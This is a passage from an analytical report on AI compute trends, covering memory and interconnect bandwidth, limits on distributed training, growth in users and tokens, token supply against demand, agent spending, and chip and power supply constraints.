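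Loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had about the same loss. But Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that their capability scores were 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan makes the same general point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also makes Anthropic's own loss curve public.

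A large part of the progress in open models doesn't show up in the loss of their base models. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). This share may be different for the leading closed developers.

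Loss has also improved faster than measured capability. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, while two indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. A sevenfold faster fall in loss is therefore not evidence that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, let alone that OpenAI's stock of chips is growing that quickly.

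### Does software count as growth of the substrate?

Genewein and colleagues argue that software gains should be counted, because better algorithms make a given set of chips comparable to a larger one, and the source of the gain makes little difference to what AI systems will be able to do. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect better hardware and software to cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. A forecast based on chips alone would miss most of that fall. At fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

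The case against counting better software is that it isn't part of the "substrate". A better training method adds no memory, cables or power supplies, and it doesn't make chips faster. The gain is also limited to particular work. A method that trains a language model with a third of the operations doesn't help a weather simulation on the same machine, while a chip three times as fast could help with both. In Patel and Han's experiment, most of the gain came from better text, which is even less like hardware than a training method is.

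Another reason to keep training compute and software progress separate is that compute is easier to measure. OpenAI chose to track compute in 2018 because it is unusually easy to quantify, unlike algorithms and data. The estimated gain from software still ranges from threefold to sixfold a year, so including it makes a fairly well-measured trend much less certain. Combining the two can also hide a slowdown. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while software progress rose from threefold to sixfold, effective compute would keep growing 15-fold a year, even though hardware growth had slowed by more than 40% on a logarithmic scale.

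Physical compute is the right measure for a claim about hardware, and effective compute belongs in a separate claim about capability. Physical compute and algorithms still affect each other, because better algorithms make long training runs less worthwhile and bigger runs make some algorithms worth using. If companies stopped adding chips, effective compute would keep rising for a while, but probably more slowly than the past software trend suggests.

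## Is the movement of data between chips, data centres and continents keeping pace?

The answer depends largely on distance. The bandwidth between a leading chip and its memory has grown by more than 40% a year since 2017, about as fast as the chip's arithmetic speed has grown. The capacity of the best new transatlantic cable has grown by less than 20% a year. The delay in sending data has fallen little at any distance.

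| Connection | Technology | Bandwidth | Growth per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to memory | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 0.9 TB/s per chip (2017) to 22 TB/s (2026) | 43% | A few hundred nanoseconds |
| Chip to chip in a rack | NVLink | 0.3 TB/s per chip (2017) to 3.6 TB/s (2026) | 32% | About 10 microseconds for eight chips to combine results |
| Rack to rack | InfiniBand or Ethernet | 50 Gb/s per chip (2017) to 1,600 Gb/s (2026) | 47% | About 1 microsecond for one message |
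| Data centre to data centre | Optical fibre | 100 Gb/s per wavelength (2010) to 1,600 Gb/s (2024) | 22% | 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km |
| Continent to continent | Subsea cable | 160 Tb/s per cable (2018) to 480 Tb/s (about 2025) | 17% | About 33 milliseconds across the Atlantic |

(TB/s means trillions of bytes per second. Gb/s and Tb/s mean billions and trillions of bits per second, and a byte is eight bits.)

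### The memory wall

Engineers have complained for decades that processors gain speed faster than the memory that feeds them, a problem they call the memory wall. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing performance had doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity about every four years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, a chip's computing performance grows 20-fold over a decade but its bandwidth only 5.4-fold, so it can do nearly four times as much arithmetic for every byte it can fetch.

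That study is a few years old, and the newest chips look different. The next table uses Nvidia's specifications. Its last column divides 16-bit operations per second by bytes of memory bandwidth per second, so a rising number means that computing speed is growing faster than memory bandwidth.

| Chip | On sale since | Memory, TB/s | NVLink, TB/s | Network, Gb/s | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
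| V100 | 2017 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 50 | 140 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 200 | 200 |
| H100 | 2022 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 400 | 300 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 8 | 1.8 | 400 | 310 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 8 | 1.8 | 800 | 310 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 22 | 3.6 | 1,600 | – |

The number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to move one byte from memory doubled between the V100 and the H100. It has hardly changed in the roughly four years since, so memory is still a bottleneck but not a much worse one. The GB300 was a small step backwards at low precision, because its faster 4-bit arithmetic came with no extra memory bandwidth. Memory roughly kept pace in Rubin, where it is 2.75 times as fast as in the GB300, while 4-bit arithmetic is 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast, depending on whether the chip is training a model or running one.

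However, memory bandwidth is expensive. Nvidia (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the fastest, most expensive and most contested kind of memory in an AI data centre, and demand for it exceeds supply.

### Seventy million terabytes a second

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by that type's bandwidth. The main difficulty is that Nvidia reports its sales of H100 and H200 chips together, although the H200's memory is over 40% faster. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share of sales followed an S-curve and fitted the curve to six public clues, such as reports of unsold stock. Uncertainty about which variants of each chip sold best only widens the estimates to 68–75 million TB/s for the total and 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold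 a year for its growth.

Most of this growth comes from selling more chips. Between the A100 and the GB200, the bandwidth of Nvidia's best chip grew about 1.5-fold a year. If the average chip improved at that pace, the number of chips must have grown about 2.7-fold a year, which accounts for roughly 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Memory bandwidth and computing power have grown roughly in step. The 4.1-fold annual growth in bandwidth is faster than the 3.3-fold growth Epoch AI reported for computing power over the same period, but it describes a total that starts from nothing in 2022. This inflates its early growth, so comparing levels is safer. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s. That many H100s would have a memory bandwidth of 67 million TB/s, which is close to Epoch AI's total. The world's AI chips therefore have about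 as much bandwidth for each 8-bit operation as an H100 has.

Epoch AI counts only HBM, so the total misses chips that keep their data in memory on the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's processor, which has no HBM but moves data at 150 TB/s. Such chips are still a small part of the market, but if they became common, the HBM total would no longer be a good measure of how fast the world's chips can read data.

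### Why agents need fast links

A leading model does not fit on a single chip, so chips have to exchange data constantly. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, doubled in speed with Blackwell in 2024, after a smaller increase with the H100, and doubled again with Rubin in 2026. The number of GPUs it connects has grown even more, from usually eight in an H100 server to 72 in a GB300 rack. The combined NVLink bandwidth of such a group rose from about 7 TB/s to 130 TB/s in two years, because the group had nine times as many GPUs and each GPU's connection was twice as fast.

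The same chip can produce far more when it works in a larger group. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Nvidia's B200 ran the model DeepSeek R1. Each chip produced 941 tokens a second in a server with eight GPUs and 4,130 in a rack with 72.

The gain matters most for agents, because an agent sends the model its whole history at every step of a task, including the files it has read and the results of its commands. In recorded programming sessions, the median request had 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. To avoid processing the history again each time, the system stores the intermediate results in a KV cache. In long sessions, the cache takes up so much memory that capacity can become the bottleneck before bandwidth or arithmetic does. *Heterogeneous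 Computing* (2026) calls this the memory capacity wall and predicts that the links between chips will be the next bottleneck.

When the cache no longer fits in HBM, the system can move it to slower memory or delete it and redo the work later. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius compared these two options on a server with eight B300 chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes the test, which kept 512 programming sessions active for eight hours. With HBM alone, 60% of the work of reading inputs went into reprocessing text from earlier in the session. Adding a shared store of flash memory raised output 3.7-fold, and the share of successful requests that got their first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had an incentive to choose a workload that benefits from it.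 The chips did the same arithmetic per second in both cases, so a measure based on FLOP/s would show no difference between the two systems.

### A measure that includes the links

Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to correct for this. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It models how many tokens a system can produce on a fixed workload and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents.

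The definition of the workload has to include how fast each user receives tokens, because a system can raise its total output by serving each user more slowly. On a Vera Rubin rack, increasing the number of simultaneous requests from five to 1,536 raised total output 61-fold. Each user's speed fell from 161 tokens a second to 32, and the wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about nine.

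Nexithon Technologies reports that, on the index, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agents' work. The GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. A B300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of the same chip in a group of eight. SemiAnalysis measured a much larger difference, 4.4-fold, but the two tests used different chips and workloads.

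Li combined this index with chip sales data to calculate the 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for agents' work, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity. Measuring hardware growth by FLOP/s alone therefore understates recent progress in the work for which demand is growing fastest.

The 4.6-fold growth may not continue, because part of it comes from replacing older chips with Blackwell racks. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips by the end of 2025, enough to fill about 47,000 racks. Once most of the world's chips are in such racks, the index can grow faster than computing power only if the next generation improves memory and links by more than arithmetic speed. Rubin may do so. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that a Vera Rubin rack does up to 30 times as much work on AI agent tasks per megawatt as a GB300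 rack, but this is Nvidia's measurement of its own product in the most favourable case.

Software changes also make such comparisons hard to interpret. According to Wing VC, AMD's MI355X chip went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on the same model between February and May 2026 because programmers improved an open-source program that runs models. This 19-fold gain without new hardware is larger than most differences between generations of chips.

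### How far can one training run spread?

Training makes heavier demands on the links than inference does, because all the chips are adjusting the same set of weights. Developers can divide the work among chips in four ways:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and different text to learn from. The groups average their adjustments after every step.
- Tensor parallelism splits the grid of weights in each layer, so the chips have to combine partial results within every layer.
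- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results along like workers on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism applies to models whose layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and puts these on different chips.

With all four, smaller pieces of work require more data movement per operation. Multiplying two grids of *n* × *n* numbers takes *n*³ multiplications but moves only about 3*n*² numbers, so each number moved supports about *n*/3 multiplications. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that at 8-bit precision an H100 needs grids of about 896 × 896 to keep its arithmetic units busy. If developers split the work into smaller pieces, those units sit idle while data arrives from memory. The same reasoning applies to the network.

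Developers can make the pieces larger again by processing more text in each step, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, more text hardly improves the adjustment to the weights. They can also make the model wider, but nobody knows how much depth they can give up for width without making the model worse.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a model of a three-month training run. The table adds the dates when training compute would reach their thresholds if it kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level.

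| Size of the run | What happens | Date on the fivefold trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | With ordinary links between servers, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data | Spring 2027 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | With the fastest links of 2024, delays start to leave chips idle | Spring 2030 |
| 10³¹ FLOP | Delays make it impossible to finish in three months | Autumn 2031 |

The last limit is latency, which sets a minimum time for each training step however many chips a developer buys. A model with *L* layers has to do at least 4*L* matrix multiplications one after another in each step. With 100 layers and an unavoidable delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The model also needs about 20 training tokens per weight, and the critical batch size limits how many it can process in a step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a limit of 4 million tokens.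 Three months then allow about 2.2 billion steps, enough to train a model with 440 trillion weights using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Running short of bandwidth is less serious than being limited by delay, when extra chips don't raise total output. With too little bandwidth, buying more chips and cables still raises it, although each chip spends more of its time waiting.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider these thresholds accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100, because the formula squares most of its inputs. Their main assumption is that the critical batch size grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute. If it grows with the cube root, as one study found, the first threshold could rise about a thousandfold. Cutting delays to a tenth would allow runs up to a hundred times larger, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology can do better than that.

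In the formula, the first threshold also depends on how fast the links are relative to the chips' arithmetic. It is about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for servers with A100 chips, but only about 2 × 10²⁸ for servers with the H100, whose arithmetic had improved more than its memory and network. Nvidia's figures for a rack of 72 GB200 chips give roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, mainly because many more chips share fast links. Newer hardware has therefore raised the first threshold about tenfold since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote.

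The largest planned data centre could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days in early 2028, so the number of chips in a single data centre is likely to limit training before the links between them do. Reinforcement learning further eases the limit set by those links, because thousands of copies of a model can attempt tasks separately and need to exchange only their results and the updated weights.

### Training across several sites

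If one site is too small, developers can connect several, but only some kinds of parallelism work over long distances. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres.

Suppose two sites that far apart, with a total of 100,000 H100s, train a trillion-weight model on 4 million tokens per step. At a third of their peak speed, the chips take about 0.7 seconds per step. With data parallelism, the sites exchange their adjustments once per step, so the 5-millisecond travel time hardly matters. With tensor parallelism, they would exchange results about 400 times per step in a 100-layer model, and the travel time alone would total two seconds. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a rack and use the long links for data parallelism.

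The amount of data is the harder problem. At 16 bits per weight, each site has to send 2 terabytes to the other in every step. A link of 10 Tb/s takes 1.6 seconds to carry this, more than twice as long as the step. A link of 100 Tb/s takes 0.16 seconds, much of which can overlap with computation. A company that lays its own fibre could build the faster link with about 63 wavelengths at 1,600 Gb/s each.

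Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. In late 2025 Microsoft connected new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, with dedicated fibre so that it could use both for the same training run.

A different approach is to communicate less often. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If the two sites in the example exchanged data once every 500 steps, they would need an average bandwidth of under 50 Gb/s. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 GPUs on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 8,000 times less than Grok 4's training. It showed that the method works over the public internet,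 but it was too small to show much about whether a leading developer could use the method without losing quality.

### The public internet

The internet is growing much more slowly than the networks inside data centres. The research firm TeleGeography put international internet capacity at about 1,500 Tb/s in 2024, 22% more than a year earlier. Growth in 2020 was about 35%. At 22% a year, capacity doubles every three and a half years. By comparison, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every six months while it was growing 4.1-fold a year.

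New subsea cables carry more data mainly because they contain more fibres. MAREA, which Microsoft and Facebook finished in 2017, has eight fibre pairs and was designed for 160 Tb/s. Meta's newer Anjana has 24 pairs and a capacity of 480 Tb/s, so the capacity per pair is 20 Tb/s in both. Each wavelength on a fibre can carry far more data than it could in 2010, but wavelengths that carry more data also take up more of the fibre's spectrum.

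Epoch AI calculates that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips is about 300,000 times global internet traffic, which implies traffic of roughly 230 TB/s. A single rack of 72 GB200 chips has 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so it can read data from its own memory more than twice as fast as the whole internet moves it. The comparison is uneven because internet traffic is data people actually send, often over thousands of kilometres, while memory bandwidth is a maximum rate over a few millimetres. Much of that bandwidth is also used to read the same weights repeatedly.

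Slow growth in cables has not held AI back much so far, because text uses very little data. A chatbot answering at 50 tokens a second sends about 200 bytes a second, while a high-definition video stream sends thousands of times as much. Even an agent's request of 142,000 tokens is about half a megabyte. Services that generate video, or send an agent a constant stream from a camera, would need to move far more data.

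### More bandwidth, the same delay

The time to deliver a message is roughly *d* + *S*/*B*, where *d* is the delay, *S* the size of the message and *B* the bandwidth. More bandwidth reduces only the second term. Over a 1,000-kilometre link with a delay of 5 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 10 Tb/s, 2 terabytes take 1.605 seconds to deliver, and ten times the bandwidth cuts this to 0.165 seconds. A one-megabyte message takes 5.0008 milliseconds over the same link, and ten times the bandwidth saves less than a microsecond.

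Companies can keep adding bandwidth by laying more fibres for as long as they are willing to pay for them, but they cannot keep reducing delay. Hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air instead of glass, cuts travel time by about a third. Faster fibre could cut it little further, because the signal is then already moving at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum.

Switches and software cause much of the delay inside a data centre, so engineers can still reduce it. But larger sites add travel time. A signal takes 5 microseconds to cross a kilometre of fibre, so crossing a site two kilometres wide takes 10 microseconds, more than the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed for a whole multiplication and its communication. The larger the site, the more carefully developers have to place the chips that exchange data most often.

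## How fast are AI models being put to use?

The number of people using ChatGPT, the largest AI service, is growing about 1.6-fold a year, and the share of American firms that use AI is growing about 1.4-fold. The number of tokens that models process has grown several times faster, and at one leading developer, researchers' spending on agents has recently doubled every month. Growth in users and adoption by firms is limited by how many people and firms there are. Token use and spending on agents have no such limit, but they depend on chips, the supply of which is growing more slowly.

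### People

The table shows how many people use the main services. Most of the figures are from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

| Service | Users | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100 million a week (November 2023), 700 million (July 2025), 900 million (February 2026), 1.2 billion (September 2026) | OpenAI |
| Gemini | 900 million a month (May 2026), 1 billion (about August 2026) | Google |
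| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | Meta |
| Claude, mobile app only | 9 million a month (August 2025), 157 million (August 2026) | Similarweb's estimate |
| Grok | 117 million a month (March 2026) | SpaceX |

ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 3.2-fold a year until July 2025, and about 1.6-fold a year from then until September 2026. OpenAI had expected to reach a billion by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Claude's mobile app grew 17-fold in a year, but from a small base. Many of its users probably use ChatGPT too, so adding up the services' users would count some people more than once.

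Each company also counts users differently. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, about a quarter fewer than Google announced. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics, according to which OpenAI counts logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone who has two accounts or deletes their cookies can therefore be counted twice. Duplicates don't affect the growth rate if their share stays constant, but a change in how users are counted would, and it is unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public figures.

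If ChatGPT kept growing 1.6-fold a year, by about the end of 2030 it would have more weekly users than the world has people (a little over 8 billion). OpenAI expects slower growth. In November 2025 it projected 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). Reaching that from the present level requires growth of 1.2-fold to 1.3-fold a year.

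Use can still grow after the number of users levels off, if each person does more. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. The number of paying users has also grown faster than the total number of users, from about 35 million in July 2025 to over 100 million by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Their share of weekly users rose from 5% to about 8%, although the later count may include business users and newer plans.

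### Firms and workers

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Until late 2025, it asked about AI used in producing goods or services, so a firm that used AI only for customer service could answer no. The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, as Goldschlag reports for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation.

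In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking firms whether they used AI in any business function, and about 18% said they did (Federal Reserve, 2026). Joining these results to the earlier series would make AI use appear to nearly double in a few months, largely because of the new wording. Under the new question, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) put it at a quarter overall and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, which is too high a share to double.

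Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people whose employer uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

The polling company Gallup asks employees themselves about their use of AI. The table's latest figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the earlier ones come from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and beSpacific's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

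| US employees who use AI at work | Second quarter of 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 40% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 19% | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 8% | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, daily use grew 1.6-fold, while use of any kind grew 1.2-fold. Most of the recent growth has therefore come from people using AI more often. Daily use rose by three percentage points in each half-year, which is linear growth, though rounding and sampling error could hide a slight curve. Daily use ranges from 44% in technology to as little as 8% in some other industries.

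Heavy users account for most of the time that AI saves workers. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Only 9% of workers said that AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of the hours saved. The number of users therefore doesn't measure how much people use AI, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as a heavy user.

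### Tokens

Token counts should show how intensively people use AI, and Google has published them longest. Tunguz's *Is token consumption slowing down?* reports that Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025. Google's *Q3 earnings call* gives 980 trillion for July and more than 1.3 quadrillion for October, over 20 times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI reports that Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second by spring 2026, or about 3.1 quadrillion a month.

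| Date | Google's tokens per month | Growth since the previous figure, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | – |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | about 70-fold |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | about 3-fold |
| Spring 2026 | about 3,100 trillion | about 4.5-fold |

The yearly rates vary widely because the intervals are short, so longer comparisons are more reliable. Google's token count grew more than 20-fold in the year to October 2025 and about 6.5-fold in the year to spring 2026. Epoch AI puts Google's growth at around tenfold a year, which is higher than these figures imply for the latest year. The newsletter Exponential View gives the same rate for the world total, which it estimates at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both totals are still growing much faster than the number of users, but Google's growth rate has fallen sharply.

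Token counts are also a poor measure of use. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort, not practical value. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in intermediate steps before it gives a short answer. Google Search adds summaries that many people never asked for. If it added them to twice as many searches, Google's token count would rise even if nobody searched more.

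The totals very likely count input and output tokens together, although the two use the chips very differently. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for every output token, which would mean Google generates about 130 million output tokens a second. At 25 to one, a ratio typical of programming agents, the same total would include only 46 million output tokens.

Agents inflate the input further by resending their history at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each one, it adds 100,000 tokens of new text, but the model receives 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. The system can cache most of this history, so the computation grows less than the token count.

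Finally, a token from a large model costs far more to produce than one from a small model. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.5. A company that switched from GPT-5.5 to Kimi could produce seven times as many tokens and still pay slightly less.

### Demand against supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the demand for tokens with what the world's chips could produce. It assumed that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 (about 40% of the world's AI computing power) ran Kimi K2.6 at 35 or more tokens a second for each user. It calculated their total output for requests of different lengths, each with an answer of 1,000 tokens.

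| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Whether this is enough depends mainly on the length of the requests. If they are short or medium, the chips could serve Exponential View's world total of 5 billion tokens a second, even if all of those tokens were output. Programming agents are harder to supply. Epoch AI estimated the demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi. With about 14 million such engineers worldwide, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. For the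 longest requests, the chips could supply between an eighth of that demand and 2.5 times as much as needed.

Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and request length. Of its newer estimates, for raw computing power and for agents' work, one is higher than that figure and the other lower. If supply is *K* times demand, and demand grows *d*-fold a year while supply grows *s*-fold, demand catches up after ln *K*/ln(*d*/*s*) years. The table uses 3.4 for *s* and two possible values for *d*.

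| Supply divided by demand | Demand grows 10-fold a year | Demand grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 8.2 years |
| 100 | 4.3 years | 16 years |

With tenfold growth in demand, even a hundredfold surplus is gone in little over four years. With 4.5-fold growth, the rate for Google's tokens since October 2025, even a much smaller surplus would last longer than that. The growth rate of demand therefore matters more than the present surplus, but it is also what token counts measure least accurately. Epoch AI calls its comparison highly uncertain for similar reasons. The calculation also overstates supply by including many chips that developers need for training and experiments, and understates it by leaving out 60% of the world's computing power.

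### How the faster curve can bend

Once demand has caught up with supply, the number of tokens models produce can grow only as fast as the chips allow. Something has to close the gap between tenfold and 3.4-fold growth, a factor of 2.9 a year.

Higher prices could hold demand down to supply. How far they would have to rise depends on how strongly buyers react. If a 1% price increase reduces the quantity people buy by 1%, the price has to rise 2.9-fold a year. If it reduces the quantity by 2%, the price has to rise only 1.7-fold a year. Providers can also ration tokens without raising the listed price. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times. These measures and the rise in GPU rents in early 2026 suggest that demand had already caught up with supply in part of the market.

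The other way to close the gap is to use less computing per token. If the computing needed for the average token fell by a factor of 2.9 every year, supply could also grow tenfold. Much of this saving comes from smaller models. Kimi K2.6 scores close to what GPT-5 did in August 2025 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and it is probably much smaller than GPT-5.5. API prices (what developers pay per token) have long been falling, even for better models. GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at its launch than GPT-4 had been.

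Better serving software helps too, though OpenAI's reported gains are smaller than the gap. According to Friar, GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models, which cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI's first inference chip, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at its peak as the commercial systems in the same test. OpenAI planned to start using it by the end of 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reports that the company also cut the price of GPT-5.6 that summer.

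Prices can fall during a shortage. Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive while everyday users move to smaller models, which are improving fast enough that these users need not lose any capability. Total tokens could then keep rising steeply even if use of the largest models grew no faster than the supply of chips.

### Agents

An agent can work without anyone typing, so the number of people doesn't limit the number of agents. For example, Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent program OpenClaw, was billed $1.3 million in one month for 100 agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts this at about $13,000 per agent, or $3,000 after savings. That is about as much as an employee costs, so budgets limit how many agents a company can run.

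Public figures on agents are scarce and cover short periods. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reports that Codex, the company's programming agent, had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than three times as many as at the start of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Codex and the new ChatGPT Work together had passed 10 million users by July. That was only about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

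The steepest growth is inside OpenAI. In August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that, at the prices customers pay, the median researcher's agents would have cost close to zero a day in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. In October, Epoch AI found that spending had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives $2,400 a day for October, which fits that pace.

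Doubling every month means growing about 4,000-fold a year, so the pace cannot last. If it did, the median researcher would be using nearly $10 million worth of agents a day by the following October. The chart also looks more like a step than a steady exponential, because spending was flat for several weeks before it jumped in late July. Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers are also unusual customers, because their employer controls the supply and doesn't pay the listed price.

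Companies that do pay for AI have begun to economise. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) report that firms are moving from expensive models to open ones, and using software that sends each task to a model just good enough for it. Goldman Sachs has barred employees who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools, partly because of the expense. MacCarthy and Klaus conclude that the recent surge in use is unlikely to continue indefinitely.

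Their evidence is stronger for spending than for use. A firm that switches to a cheaper model may process more tokens. They also note that Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model at the time, had levelled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools, but revenue from a model with a constant share still grows when the total grows. A fall in the same firms' token use would be better evidence of a slowdown, but such figures are rarely public. Google has disclosed only that 330 of its cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to spring 2026, and that 35 of them passed 10 trillion. With use this concentrated, budget decisions at a few dozen companies could noticeably change the growth rate.

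## Can chip factories, power supplies and construction keep up?

Chip factories, power supplies and construction have so far kept up as the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The expansion planned for 2027 and 2028 suggests slower growth, closer to twofold a year, and the electricity grid expands much more slowly than that. The table covers the stages from silicon to a finished data centre.

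| Stage | Capacity | Recent growth per year | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million a year (2025) | About a third | 3–5 years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | 130,000–140,000 wafers a month (end of 2026) | 1.9-fold | At least 7–9 months for the equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion in sales (2025) | 1.9-fold, by value | Shortage likely through 2027 |
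| US electricity | About 1,200 gigawatts of power plants | 2% | Under 2 years for a gas or solar plant, about 5 for a grid connection, about 10 for a transmission line |
| Data centres | A gigawatt or more at the largest sites | 2.3-fold (power record for one site) | 2 years or less for a gigawatt |

### Logic wafers

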